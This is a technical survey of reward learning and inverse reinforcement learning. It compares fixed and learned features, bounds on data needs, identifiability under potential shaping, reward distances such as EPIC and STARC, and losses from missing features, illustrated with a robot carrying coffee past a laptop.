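# Fixed and Learned Features in Reward Learning

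## Reward learning, features and the hypothesis space

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or choose. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better situations. A robot, a driving program or a language model can then look for behaviour that has a high total reward. Researchers developed reward learning because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. They knew how to drive but were not confident that they could specify how much each of these should count.

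In most methods, the designer picks a short list of measurable quantities, called features, before any data arrive and considers only rewards that depend on them. This makes it possible to learn from a handful of examples, but it also excludes every reward that depends on anything else, however much later evidence supports it.

### States, policies and reward

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner wants it to keep the cup away from a laptop that is open on the desk. A simplified version of this task is enough to define the terms.

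A ten-by-ten grid divides the desk into cells. The state is the cell over which the cup hangs, so there are 100 states. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. The reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state s. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its average total discounted reward, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the discount factor, the reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

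Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Usually, many rewards would explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

### Evidence from people

The owner can demonstrate the task by guiding the arm along a good path. She can correct the robot by pushing the arm aside while it moves, or she can compare two paths and pick the better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers all of this feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people favour better options without always finding the best:

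P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

In this Boltzmann model, r(c) is the total reward of the trajectory that option c stands for, the sum runs over all options, and β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher reward. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows, the probability of picking an option with the highest reward approaches 1.

Kinds of feedback differ in their set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two paths presented. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the owner could have demonstrated. In a correction, they are all the pushes she could have given, each translated into the path that results when the push smoothly bends the rest of the movement. Nobody lists the options for demonstrations and corrections, so the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

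With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a common choice for training reward models on comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A) − r(B)) / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it, and even unlimited comparisons can't determine that amount. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, fix it by convention, requiring the rewards of all actions in a state to sum to zero. A reward is identifiable if ideal, unlimited data would determine it except for harmless changes like this one.

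### Features and the linear reward

With nothing ruled out, a reward on the desk is a list of 100 numbers, one for each cell, or equivalently a point in a space of 100 dimensions. A real desk is worse, because position varies continuously and a reward can be any function of it. Searching through all such functions is a problem in the calculus of variations, with no practical general algorithm. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the linear form to make large and even infinite state spaces tractable:

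R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w·φ(s)

Each φ is a feature, or basis function, which assigns a number to a state. Each w is a reward weight, which sets how much its feature counts. The designer supplies the features, so the learner only has to find the weights, which Ng and Russell could do with linear programming, a fast standard method.

For the desk, let φ₁ equal 1 when the cup is within two cells of the laptop and 0 otherwise. Let φ₂ equal 1 at the delivery cell, and φ₃ equal 1 in the outermost ring of cells, where the cup might fall off. Three numbers now specify a reward. The possible rewards form a 3-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional space, so the choice of features removes the other 97 dimensions before the owner has touched the arm. The set of rewards that remain is the hypothesis space. The true reward is realizable if it lies inside this space; otherwise,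 the hypothesis space is misspecified.

Abbeel and Ng's own test was similar but larger. Their grid had 128 by 128 cells, so an unrestricted reward would have needed 16,384 numbers. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells and used one feature per block, which left 64 weights to find. In another version, they kept only the features for blocks that actually carried reward, six or seven on average. A short list of features can also be enough for a physical system. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a helicopter controller that learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features.

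The linear form also simplifies the value of a policy, because the weights factor out of the sum. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature when the robot follows policy π. These totals are called feature expectations, and the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Suppose a direct path takes the cup near the laptop at steps 2 and 3 and reaches the delivery cell at step 6, while a detour avoids the laptop and reaches the delivery cell at step 8. With γ = 0.9, the direct path has a near-laptop total of 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 1.54 and a delivery total of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. For the detour, the totals are 0 and 0.43. If the weights are −2 for the laptop and 10 for delivery, the direct path has a value of 2.24 and the detour 4.30, and under the Bradley-Terry model the owner has an 89% chance of picking the detour. If the laptop weight is only −0.5, the chance drops to 44%.

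The same arithmetic, run backwards, turns a choice into evidence about the weights. If the owner always picked the better path, her choice of the detour would show that 1.54w₁ + 0.10w₂ is negative. This condition cuts the space of possible weights in half, as Jeon and colleagues note any comparison does under a linear reward. The comparison gives no information about the edge weight w₃ because neither path touches the edge. A demonstration usually narrows the weights further, because the owner has implicitly rejected many other paths, including some along the edge and some that never reach the destination.

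Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng used this fact to prove that their algorithm can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward.

### Which features, and how they combine

A linear reward limits the learner to a given list of features and to weighted sums of them. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network lets the learner combine the features in more ways, but the list stays the same.

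Bobu and colleagues write that a finite feature set is "essentially a truncation of the infinite collection of basis functions" that spans the full space of rewards, and that this holds however powerful the combining function is. Suppose the designer forgot the laptop and supplied only the delivery cell and the edge as features. A cell right beside the laptop and a cell on an empty stretch of desk then have the same feature values, (0, 0). Any function g that turns features into reward gives both cells the same reward, g(0, 0). A network that takes only these features as input therefore cannot learn to assign the two cells different rewards, whatever its size and however many demonstrations it is trained on.

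However, a finite list of features loses information only if it gives different states the same feature values. No two cells on the grid share both a row number and a column number, so a flexible enough function of these two features can represent any reward on the grid. A weighted sum of them can represent very few, because it makes the reward rise or fall steadily across the desk and so cannot put a patch of low reward around a laptop in the middle.

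The dimensions of the hypothesis space on the 100-cell desk show how the list and the rule interact:

| Features supplied | Weighted sum | Any function of the features |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per cell | 100 | 100 |
| Row number and column number | 2 | 100 |
| Near laptop, delivery cell, edge | 3 | at most 8 |
| Delivery cell, edge | 2 | at most 4 |

The 8 in the table is there because three yes-or-no features have at most eight combinations of values. Methods that feed the raw state of the world into a neural network correspond to the second row, right-hand column. They exclude very few hypotheses in advance, so the narrowing depends on the data.

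### Approximation error and estimation error

A learned reward can be wrong because the hypothesis space contains nothing close to the true reward. The distance from the true reward to the best reward in that space is the approximation error, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Limited data can also lead the learner to a reward other than the best one in the space, which causes estimation error. This error shrinks as data accumulate.

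Luo and colleagues prove a version of this split for reward models trained on comparisons. Write l(r) for how well a reward r predicts choices on average (its expected log-likelihood), l̂(r) for the same average over the comparisons actually collected, r* for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. Then

l(r*) − l(r̂) ≤ 2·sup |l(r) − l̂(r)| + inf [l(r*) − l(r)]

where the supremum (the largest value) and the infimum (the smallest) both range over the rewards that the network can represent. The supremum term is the estimation part, and it falls as the sample grows. The infimum term does not involve the sample at all.

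The same division appears when people give numerical ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a linear reward with d features fitted to N ratings. The bound has a misspecification term that does not depend on N and a noise term proportional to d/N, so twice as many features require twice as many ratings to keep the noise term the same. Approximation error can be harmless, as it is in this paper, because the part of the true reward that the features miss depends only on the prompt. That part never changes which response is best, and a method that fits differences between responses to the same prompt removes it. In contrast, a reward that omits the laptop ranks paths wrongly.

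Learning the features moves error from approximation to estimation. If the learner may construct "near the laptop" for itself, the hypothesis space grows to include rewards that a fixed list would have excluded, and the best of them is usually closer to the truth. But the data now have to settle both what the features are and how much each one counts. Bobu and colleagues describe the difficulty with a single demonstration in which the cup passes well clear of the laptop. A network that takes in the raw state can explain that path by a preference for distance from laptops, but also by a preference for upright cups or for curved trajectories. With a hand-made list that contains only the laptop distance, the question would not arise. (Their own remedy is to have people teach each feature separately, before the robot learns the weights.)

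Learning the features can take a lot of data. In Luo and colleagues' guarantee for deep networks, the term that controls the loss shrinks in proportion to N^(−b/(d+2b)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs and b measures how smooth the true reward is. For b = 1, halving this term takes 16 times as many comparisons with two inputs and 4,096 times as many with ten. These are upper bounds, so a real network may do better. Learning the features also does not eliminate approximation error. If the robot's sensors do not detect the laptop, no feature computed from their readings can represent it.

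### Judging a learned reward

Subtracting the true reward from a learned one does not reliably show how wrong the learned reward is. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*, multiplying a reward by a thousand changes no decision but creates an enormous numerical distance, while a very small reward and its exact negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite order. A sensible distance therefore normalises the rewards first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced one such distance, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every move from s to s′ for some function Φ of the state. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change the optimal policy. EPIC then correlates the two rewards over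 a chosen collection of moves, which also removes differences of scale. The result ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Regret measures the consequences of optimizing the learned reward. It is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that is best under the learned reward. The remaining measure is predictive accuracy on the person's choices that were held out of training, which is how often the learned reward ranks the chosen option higher.

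Regret can be zero even when the learned reward is badly wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. The robot goes to A, so its behavior looks correct until A becomes unreachable and it goes to C, the worst outcome. Similarly, a reward that ignores the laptop causes no regret while the laptop is in a far corner of the desk, away from every sensible route.

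The opposite failure is more dangerous, because the reward looks right on the available data and fails once a robot optimises it. Gleave and colleagues constructed such a reward, named Mirage, for a maze in which a moving point must get round a wall. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves from random exploration, smaller than the 0.036 and 0.069 of two learned rewards that produced good policies. On an expert's moves the distance was almost zero. Yet policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The distance rose, to 0.397, only when the moves came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Testing a reward on held-out choices has the same weakness, since those choices usually come from the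 same situations as the training data, and optimisation takes the robot into different ones.

Better distances between rewards track regret more closely but are not a substitute for it. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret. Their STARC distance, which also accounts for how the environment responds to actions, reached 0.86, and 0.87 with a different norm. They prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret in a given environment. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can do this for arbitrary environments. If every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same and regret is zero for any reward. The two results are compatible because STARC uses the environment's dynamics and treats all rewards as equivalent in such an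 environment.

A reward model can also be numerically accurate but predict choices poorly, or the reverse. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves this for squared error and error on pairwise comparisons. Tiny errors can reverse the order of nearly tied options, and a model can order every pair correctly while getting the sizes of the gaps badly wrong. The paper also proves that pairwise error gives no bound on regret that holds across all problems. These results matter most for studies of real people, whose true reward is unknown. Researchers cannot compute distance or regret against an unknown reward, so accuracy in predicting held-out choices is often the only one of these measures available.

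## Theory: what a fixed feature set gains in data and uniqueness

With a fixed list of features, a learner needs fewer examples, and in some cases only one reward fits the behaviour. The theorems that establish these results assume that the true reward is realizable.

### Learning from demonstrations

Since the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), a robot whose feature expectations μ(π) are close to an expert's earns nearly as much as the expert, whatever the weights w are. Abbeel and Ng make this precise for features between 0 and 1 and true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If the feature expectations of π lie within a distance ε of the expert's, written μ_E, then

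|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length ‖w‖₂ of a weight vector never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1 here. Since the bound holds for every permitted w, the robot does not need to identify the expert's.

Their algorithm looks for such a policy by alternating between guessing a reward and optimising it. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin t. If t is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the guessed reward, adds the resulting policy to the collection and repeats. Geometrically, each policy's feature expectations are a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Each round finds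 the direction in which the expert's point is furthest ahead of the collected policies' points, then adds the policy whose point is furthest in that direction.

When the algorithm stops, for every permitted reward, at least one policy in the collection falls short of the expert by at most ε. That policy may differ from one reward to another, so no single policy need match the expert on all of them. The designer can inspect the collection and pick one, or the robot can draw a policy at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within ε of the expert's. With k features, such a mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

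Abbeel and Ng prove two bounds, in which δ is the permitted chance of failure:

iterations: n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

demonstrations: m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The number of states appears in neither bound, because the expert's trajectories are used only to estimate k averages. The bound on demonstrations follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m bounded samples strays from its mean. To keep a vector of k averages within a fixed distance of the truth, each average must be √k times as accurate, which takes k times as many samples.

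With γ = 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10. If we allow a loss of ε = 1 with a 5% chance of failure, five features require about 5,300 demonstrations and 500 features require about 990,000. The constants from the proof give an iteration bound of about 3,100 for five features and 541,000 for 500. Each iteration also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, and the computation needed for that does depend on the number of states.

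The growth with k comes partly from how the proof measures distance. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) keeps the same cap on the weights but replaces the Euclidean distance with the largest gap in any single feature expectation. The difference in value cannot exceed that gap, and the paper's bound on the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k. Its definition of value can include a bonus for varied behaviour, so the comparison below is approximate. The comparison uses the same γ, loss and chance of failure, and its last row gives every cell of Abbeel and Ng's 128-by-128 grid its own feature.

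| Features | Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,300 | 17,000 |
| 500 | 990,000 | 32,000 |
| 16,384 | 44 million | 43,000 |

Under the newer bound, using a hundred times as many features only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. By this bound, most of the reduction in demonstrations comes from capping the sum of the weights at 1, which prevents large rewards on many cells. A short list of features still helps, but much less than the older bound suggests.

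These figures are all worst cases, and Abbeel and Ng needed far less data in their experiments. On the grid, their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, while a program that copied the expert's action in each state it had seen needed far more. Telling the algorithm in advance which features carried reward reduced the number further. In a driving simulator with 15 features, they gave it one two-minute demonstration of each driving style and ran 30 iterations. For the style that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the feature expectation for that lane was 0.598 for the demonstrator and 0.604 for the learned policy. They had no true reward function for driving, so they could compare feature expectations but not value.

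### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons follow a similar rule. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, converges under the Bradley-Terry model when the true reward is linear. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that with d features and n comparisons, the smallest error any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n. So 500 features take a hundred times as many comparisons as five for the same guaranteed error, the same ratio as for the numerical ratings that Lee and colleagues studied.

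Accurate weights do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy trained on the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward can fail. A pessimistic version of the estimate, which lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain, gives better policies if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant behaviour. As with the Mirage reward, optimisation tends to find the rare cases where the estimate is badly wrong.

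### Potential shaping

A learner can match an expert without knowing the expert's reward function, and even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour does not fully determine that function. The main reason is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and the potential Φ is a function of the state. This addition does not change which behaviour is optimal. EPIC removes potential shaping before comparing rewards.

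Suppose one cell beside the laptop on the ten-by-ten desk has a potential of 10 and every other cell has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, moving the cup into that cell adds 9 to the reward, and moving it out one step later subtracts 10. Discounted by one step, the 10 becomes 9, so the two changes cancel. The total discounted reward of every path from a given starting cell changes by the same amount, so the best path still keeps the cup away from the laptop, even though someone reading the new reward might conclude that the owner wants her coffee next to it.

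Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains. They assume an expert who values varied behaviour as well as reward, and who therefore follows the Boltzmann model at every step, with the long-run value of each action in place of its reward. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ sets how much variety counts, then the rewards that produce π are exactly those of the form

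r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state and the expectation is over the next state s′. The terms in v are a shaping change with potential −v. The desk allows 360 moves between neighbouring cells, so a reward for moves consists of 360 numbers. The probabilities in each of the 100 cells sum to 1, so the policy supplies 260 independent numbers and leaves 100 undetermined, one per cell. Further demonstrations make the 260 more precise but tell the learner nothing about the other 100.

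*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same for continuous states and actions, except that the reward for anything the expert never does is also undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that to identify the reward more precisely, the learner must either restrict the form of the reward or use a normalisation that fixes the potential.

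Under other assumptions about the expert, demonstrations narrow down the reward even less. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, in which a safety rule lets the expert choose the second action at most three quarters of the time. The second action is worth 2 more than the first, and the expert chooses it as often as the rule allows. Any advantage of 1.1 or more would produce the same behaviour, so the demonstrations set only a lower limit on the advantage.

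Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose someone puts a book on the desk that blocks the cell with the potential of 10, so the push that used to move the cup there now leaves it in place. If the reward depends on the cup's position and the push, the robot can push against the book forever, earning the extra 9 at each step without ever losing the 10 for leaving the cell. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that a learned reward is certain to give the right policy in every slightly changed environment, under any safety limits, only if the learner has recovered the true reward up to a constant. IRL with an unrestricted reward can't meet this condition in any environment with more than one state.

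More varied evidence can help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, or act under different dynamics, can determine that reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities. They also found that no number of experts is enough in the common case where part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use imperfect demonstrators and keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount. Adding a demonstrator can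 shrink this set but never enlarge it, and a constant reward always remains in the set because it fits any behaviour.

### When features make the reward unique

Restricting the reward to a few features can remove the ambiguity with a single expert in a single environment. To state the condition, write each feature as a column of numbers with one entry for every pair of state and action, and collect the columns in a matrix F. The shaping changes have a matrix too, B, with one column per state, which holds the change that results from giving this state a potential of 1 and all others 0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition is

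rank [F, B] = rank F + rank B

where the rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. The equation holds when no shaping change, apart from the change of zero, is also a weighted sum of features. (If there are safety limits, B gets an extra column for each of them.) The proof idea is short. Two rewards that explain the same behaviour differ by a shaping change. If both are weighted sums of features, so is their difference. The only difference that fits both descriptions is zero, so the two rewards are the same.

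A constant feature breaks the condition. A potential of 1 in every state changes every reward by γ − 1, which is −0.1 for γ = 0.9, so adding a constant to every reward is a shaping change. The condition also fails if the features add up to a constant, as they do with one feature per cell. This failure is mild because adding a constant to the reward changes no decision here. Rolland and colleagues handle it with a second version of their test, which requires the rank to be one lower and identifies the reward up to a constant.

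The desk also has a less obvious ambiguity, because every move takes the cup to a neighbouring cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the cup alternates between black and white. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 1 from every white one then changes the total discounted reward from a given starting cell by the same amount on every path. From a black cell, the cup gains 0.9 and then loses 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9, and each later pair of steps cancels in the same way. From a white cell, it loses 1 at once and the rest cancels. The pattern therefore cannot be detected from demonstrations, and a learner with one feature per cell could add any multiple of it to the reward. A learner with only the features for the laptop, the delivery cell and the edge cannot, because all three features are 0 on some black and some white cells of the open desk,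 so the reward there must be 0 too. The same cells rule out adding a constant, so the condition holds and all three weights are identifiable.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two lists of features in a six-by-six grid with two safety limits. The short list, with one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, met the condition, while the long list, with one for each of the 36 cells, did not. They gave the learner the expert's exact behaviour, so a shortage of data did not affect the results. With either list, the learner reproduced the expert almost perfectly under the original limits. When they lifted the limits, the policy trained on the 20-feature reward lost about 10⁻¹³ in value and the policy trained on the 36-feature reward lost 0.0017, which is small but much larger than numerical error.

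They then repeated the test with a learner that ignored the safety limits and had to explain their effects through the reward. The long list fitted the original task better than the short one, with a loss of 0.01 against 0.10. It did worse when the limits were removed, with a loss of 0.59 against 0.29, because the extra features had helped the learner to imitate limits that no longer applied.

Rolland and colleagues ran their test on a standard economic model of a firm's investment decisions. The model has 400 states, which combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and the firm chooses among 20 rates of investment. They used two experts, whose productivity fluctuated by different amounts. Productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, so an unrestricted reward is not identifiable. The test confirmed this, because its matrix had rank 552 and identification up to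 a constant requires rank 799.

They then restricted the reward to three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The matrix for this case has 803 columns, 400 for each expert's values and three for the weights. Its rank is also 803, so the reward is exactly identifiable, and their algorithm recovered it. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1, because output and remaining capital are worth something to the firm and investment costs money.

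This confirms the theorem but doesn't test whether real firms have such a reward, because Rolland and colleagues built the true reward from the three features, one of which includes an exact value for the curvature of the production function. They also knew the transition probabilities, which are usually estimated from data. Small estimation errors can change the rank of a matrix, so they give a version of their test for unrestricted rewards that requires a safety margin proportional to the error.

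### Weaker assumptions than a fixed list

Work from 2025 obtains some of the same gains without a designer who knows the right features. One approach is to supply a long list of features and assume that most of the weights are zero. Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of d features count, the best achievable error from n comparisons falls from d/n to (k/n)·log(d/k). With five relevant features among 500, the numerator drops from 500 to about 23. It would be 5 if the relevant features were known in advance, so not knowing them raises the error by a factor of four or five, up to constants. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights achieves close to this rate. The method still requires the relevant features to be on the list.

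Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do not require a fixed list of features. They study rewards that change over time, like those of an animal that explores, gets thirsty and later heads home, and test two assumptions. The first is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that it finds the smallest number of changes that can explain the behaviour, though the true reward may have changed more often.

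The algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid with five changes over 50 steps. Given the expert's exact policy, it found all five every time. From 200,000 trajectories, it found 1.1 on average, so its explanation was simpler than the true one. It needed 8 million trajectories to find all five reliably.

Their second assumption is that the reward at every moment is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the learner does not know. If each moment's reward is a column of a matrix, the matrix then has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that convex optimisation can handle. In a grid whose true features marked a home cell and a water cell, the method recovered mixtures of the two features from the expert's exact policy. It could not separate them, because different mixtures give the same reward when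 the weights are adjusted to match. Before plotting the result, they used the true features to pick the right mixture.

The learned reward also transferred to a grid with new barriers. There, its policy gave the true expert's behaviour a log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward. A standard method that had the true features but assumed the reward was constant over time scored −1.324. So in this test, wrongly assuming a constant reward lowered the log-likelihood more than not knowing the features did.

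Normalisation is another option, and it places no limit on how the reward varies across states. Shaping leaves one number per state undetermined, so one equation per state is enough to fix it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires a chosen weighted average of the rewards in each state to equal a known value. For example, doing nothing might always have a reward of zero, a convention that economists use in models of repeated choice. The method first estimates the expert's policy and then solves a linear equation for long-run values, from which the reward follows directly. Both steps can use flexible models such as neural networks. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in the reward is at most proportional to

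(1/(1−γ)) · ( ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(p·n)) )

Here n is the number of observed transitions, d_F and d_U measure the complexity of the value model and the policy model, and p is the smallest probability the expert gives any action. ε_F is an approximation error, which is zero if the value model is rich enough. The two square roots are estimation errors. A more flexible value model makes ε_F smaller and d_F larger. The last term grows when the expert almost never takes some action, because the method depends on the logarithm of that action's probability.

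In a simulation with 2,500 trajectories, the number of actions increased from 5 to 40. An older neural method, which learns values only from moments when the expert took one reference action, ended with a mean squared error above 4. The new method can use all of the data, and its error stayed below 0.5.

A normalisation is an assumption about the reward that can be false. For example, doing nothing may well have a negative reward if the cup is hanging over the laptop. The paper proves that such a mistake does not affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, where any reward that explains the behaviour gives the same differences in value. The mistake does matter when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone reads the reward as a description of what the expert cares about.

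### A unique answer can be wrong

The rank condition depends only on the features and the dynamics, not on anything about the owner, so a feature list that omits the laptop can also satisfy it. In the desk example, the features for the delivery cell and the edge satisfy the condition by themselves, and IRL would return a single pair of weights. If the features approximate the true reward closely in every state, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm loses correspondingly little, but omitting the laptop causes a larger error than that.

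The two paths from the coffee task show that a unique answer can be far from correct. The owner picked the detour 89% of the time, although its delivery total was only 0.43, against 0.53 for the direct path. Suppose delivery is the learner's only feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exactly one weight reproduces the 89%, about −20. This weight implies that the owner does not want her coffee delivered, and more comparisons of these two paths would only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

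## Theory: the loss when the true reward lies outside the feature set

Omitting the laptop causes no loss if the owner doesn't care about it or if every path keeps the same distance from it. Otherwise, the loss depends on the missing feature's weight and on how far the robot's behaviour can drift without the robot detecting it. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) bounds the loss in terms of these two quantities.

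The teacher has a true reward w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features and the weight vector w* is scaled to length 1. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and deletes the rest, but it can also combine several features into one number. The learner watches the teacher and looks for a policy that matches the teacher's feature expectations as far as it can observe them.

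### Teaching risk

If the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector v with Av = 0, the learner cannot tell the policies apart. The teaching risk is the most that such an invisible difference of length 1 can be worth:

ρ = max { w*·v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

ρ equals the length of the part of w* that A maps to zero. When A only deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the deleted features' squared weights. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that affects the true reward and 1 if it sees none of it.

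In the desk example, let the weights be −2 for the laptop, 10 for delivery and 0 for the edge. Without the laptop feature, the teaching risk is 2/√104 ≈ 0.20. Suppose the owner demonstrates the detour, which arrives at step 8 and has a value of 4.30. Another path also arrives at step 8 but passes the laptop at steps 2 and 3, which reduces its value to 1.23. Both paths have the same delivery total, so the robot may choose the second and lose more than 70% of the value, even though the risk is only 0.20. The risk is low because delivery has a large weight, but every sensible path delivers the coffee, so the paths differ mainly in whether they pass the laptop.

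Haug and colleagues' first theorem covers learners that match the teacher only approximately. Let π_T be the teacher's policy and π_L the learner's, and suppose that their observed feature expectations are less than ε apart. Then

|w*·μ(π_T) − w*·μ(π_L)| < ε/σ + ρ·D

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector that has no invisible part. The proof splits the difference μ(π_T) − μ(π_L) into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, because otherwise A would stretch it to length ε or more. Since w* has length 1, this part changes the value by less than ε/σ. The invisible part has length at most D, and by the definition of ρ, it changes the value by at most ρ per unit of length.

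More demonstrations reduce ε and therefore the first term, which is an estimation error, but they do not change the second term.

### A corridor of five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. The learner starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and there is one feature per cell. The best policy goes right until it reaches cell 5, then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

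Suppose the learner sees only the feature for the middle cell. That cell has a reward of 0, so all of w* is invisible to the learner and the teaching risk is 1. The mirror image of the best policy goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. It passes through the middle cell as often as the best policy does, so a learner that matches the middle cell's total can end up with either policy. With γ = 0.9 and w* scaled to length 1, the best policy has a value of 3.92 and its mirror image has a value of −3.92, the lowest of any policy.

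The teacher can limit the worst-case loss by demonstrating a policy with a lower value. One such policy goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, for a value of 1.32. Among policies that don't randomise, the learner can confuse it only with its mirror image, which alternates between cells 2 and 3 and has a value of −1.32. The worst outcome is now −1.32 instead of −3.92. The teaching risk is still 1, but the demonstrated policy differs less from its mirror image because it spends about half its time in a cell that the learner can see. This demonstration is better only in the worst case. If the learner were equally likely to pick the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, the average value would be 0 after either demonstration.

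A different demonstration becomes the better choice once the learner also sees cell 5. The optimal policy visits cell 5 more than any other policy does, so a learner that matches its total for that cell must go right from every cell. The optimal demonstration therefore leads to the optimal policy, while the cautious one can still lead to a loss of 2.65 because the learner cannot distinguish cell 4 from cell 2. The table assumes an optimal demonstration and exact matching.

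| Cells the learner sees | Teaching risk | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8.30 | 7.85 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.77 | 6.43 | 0 |
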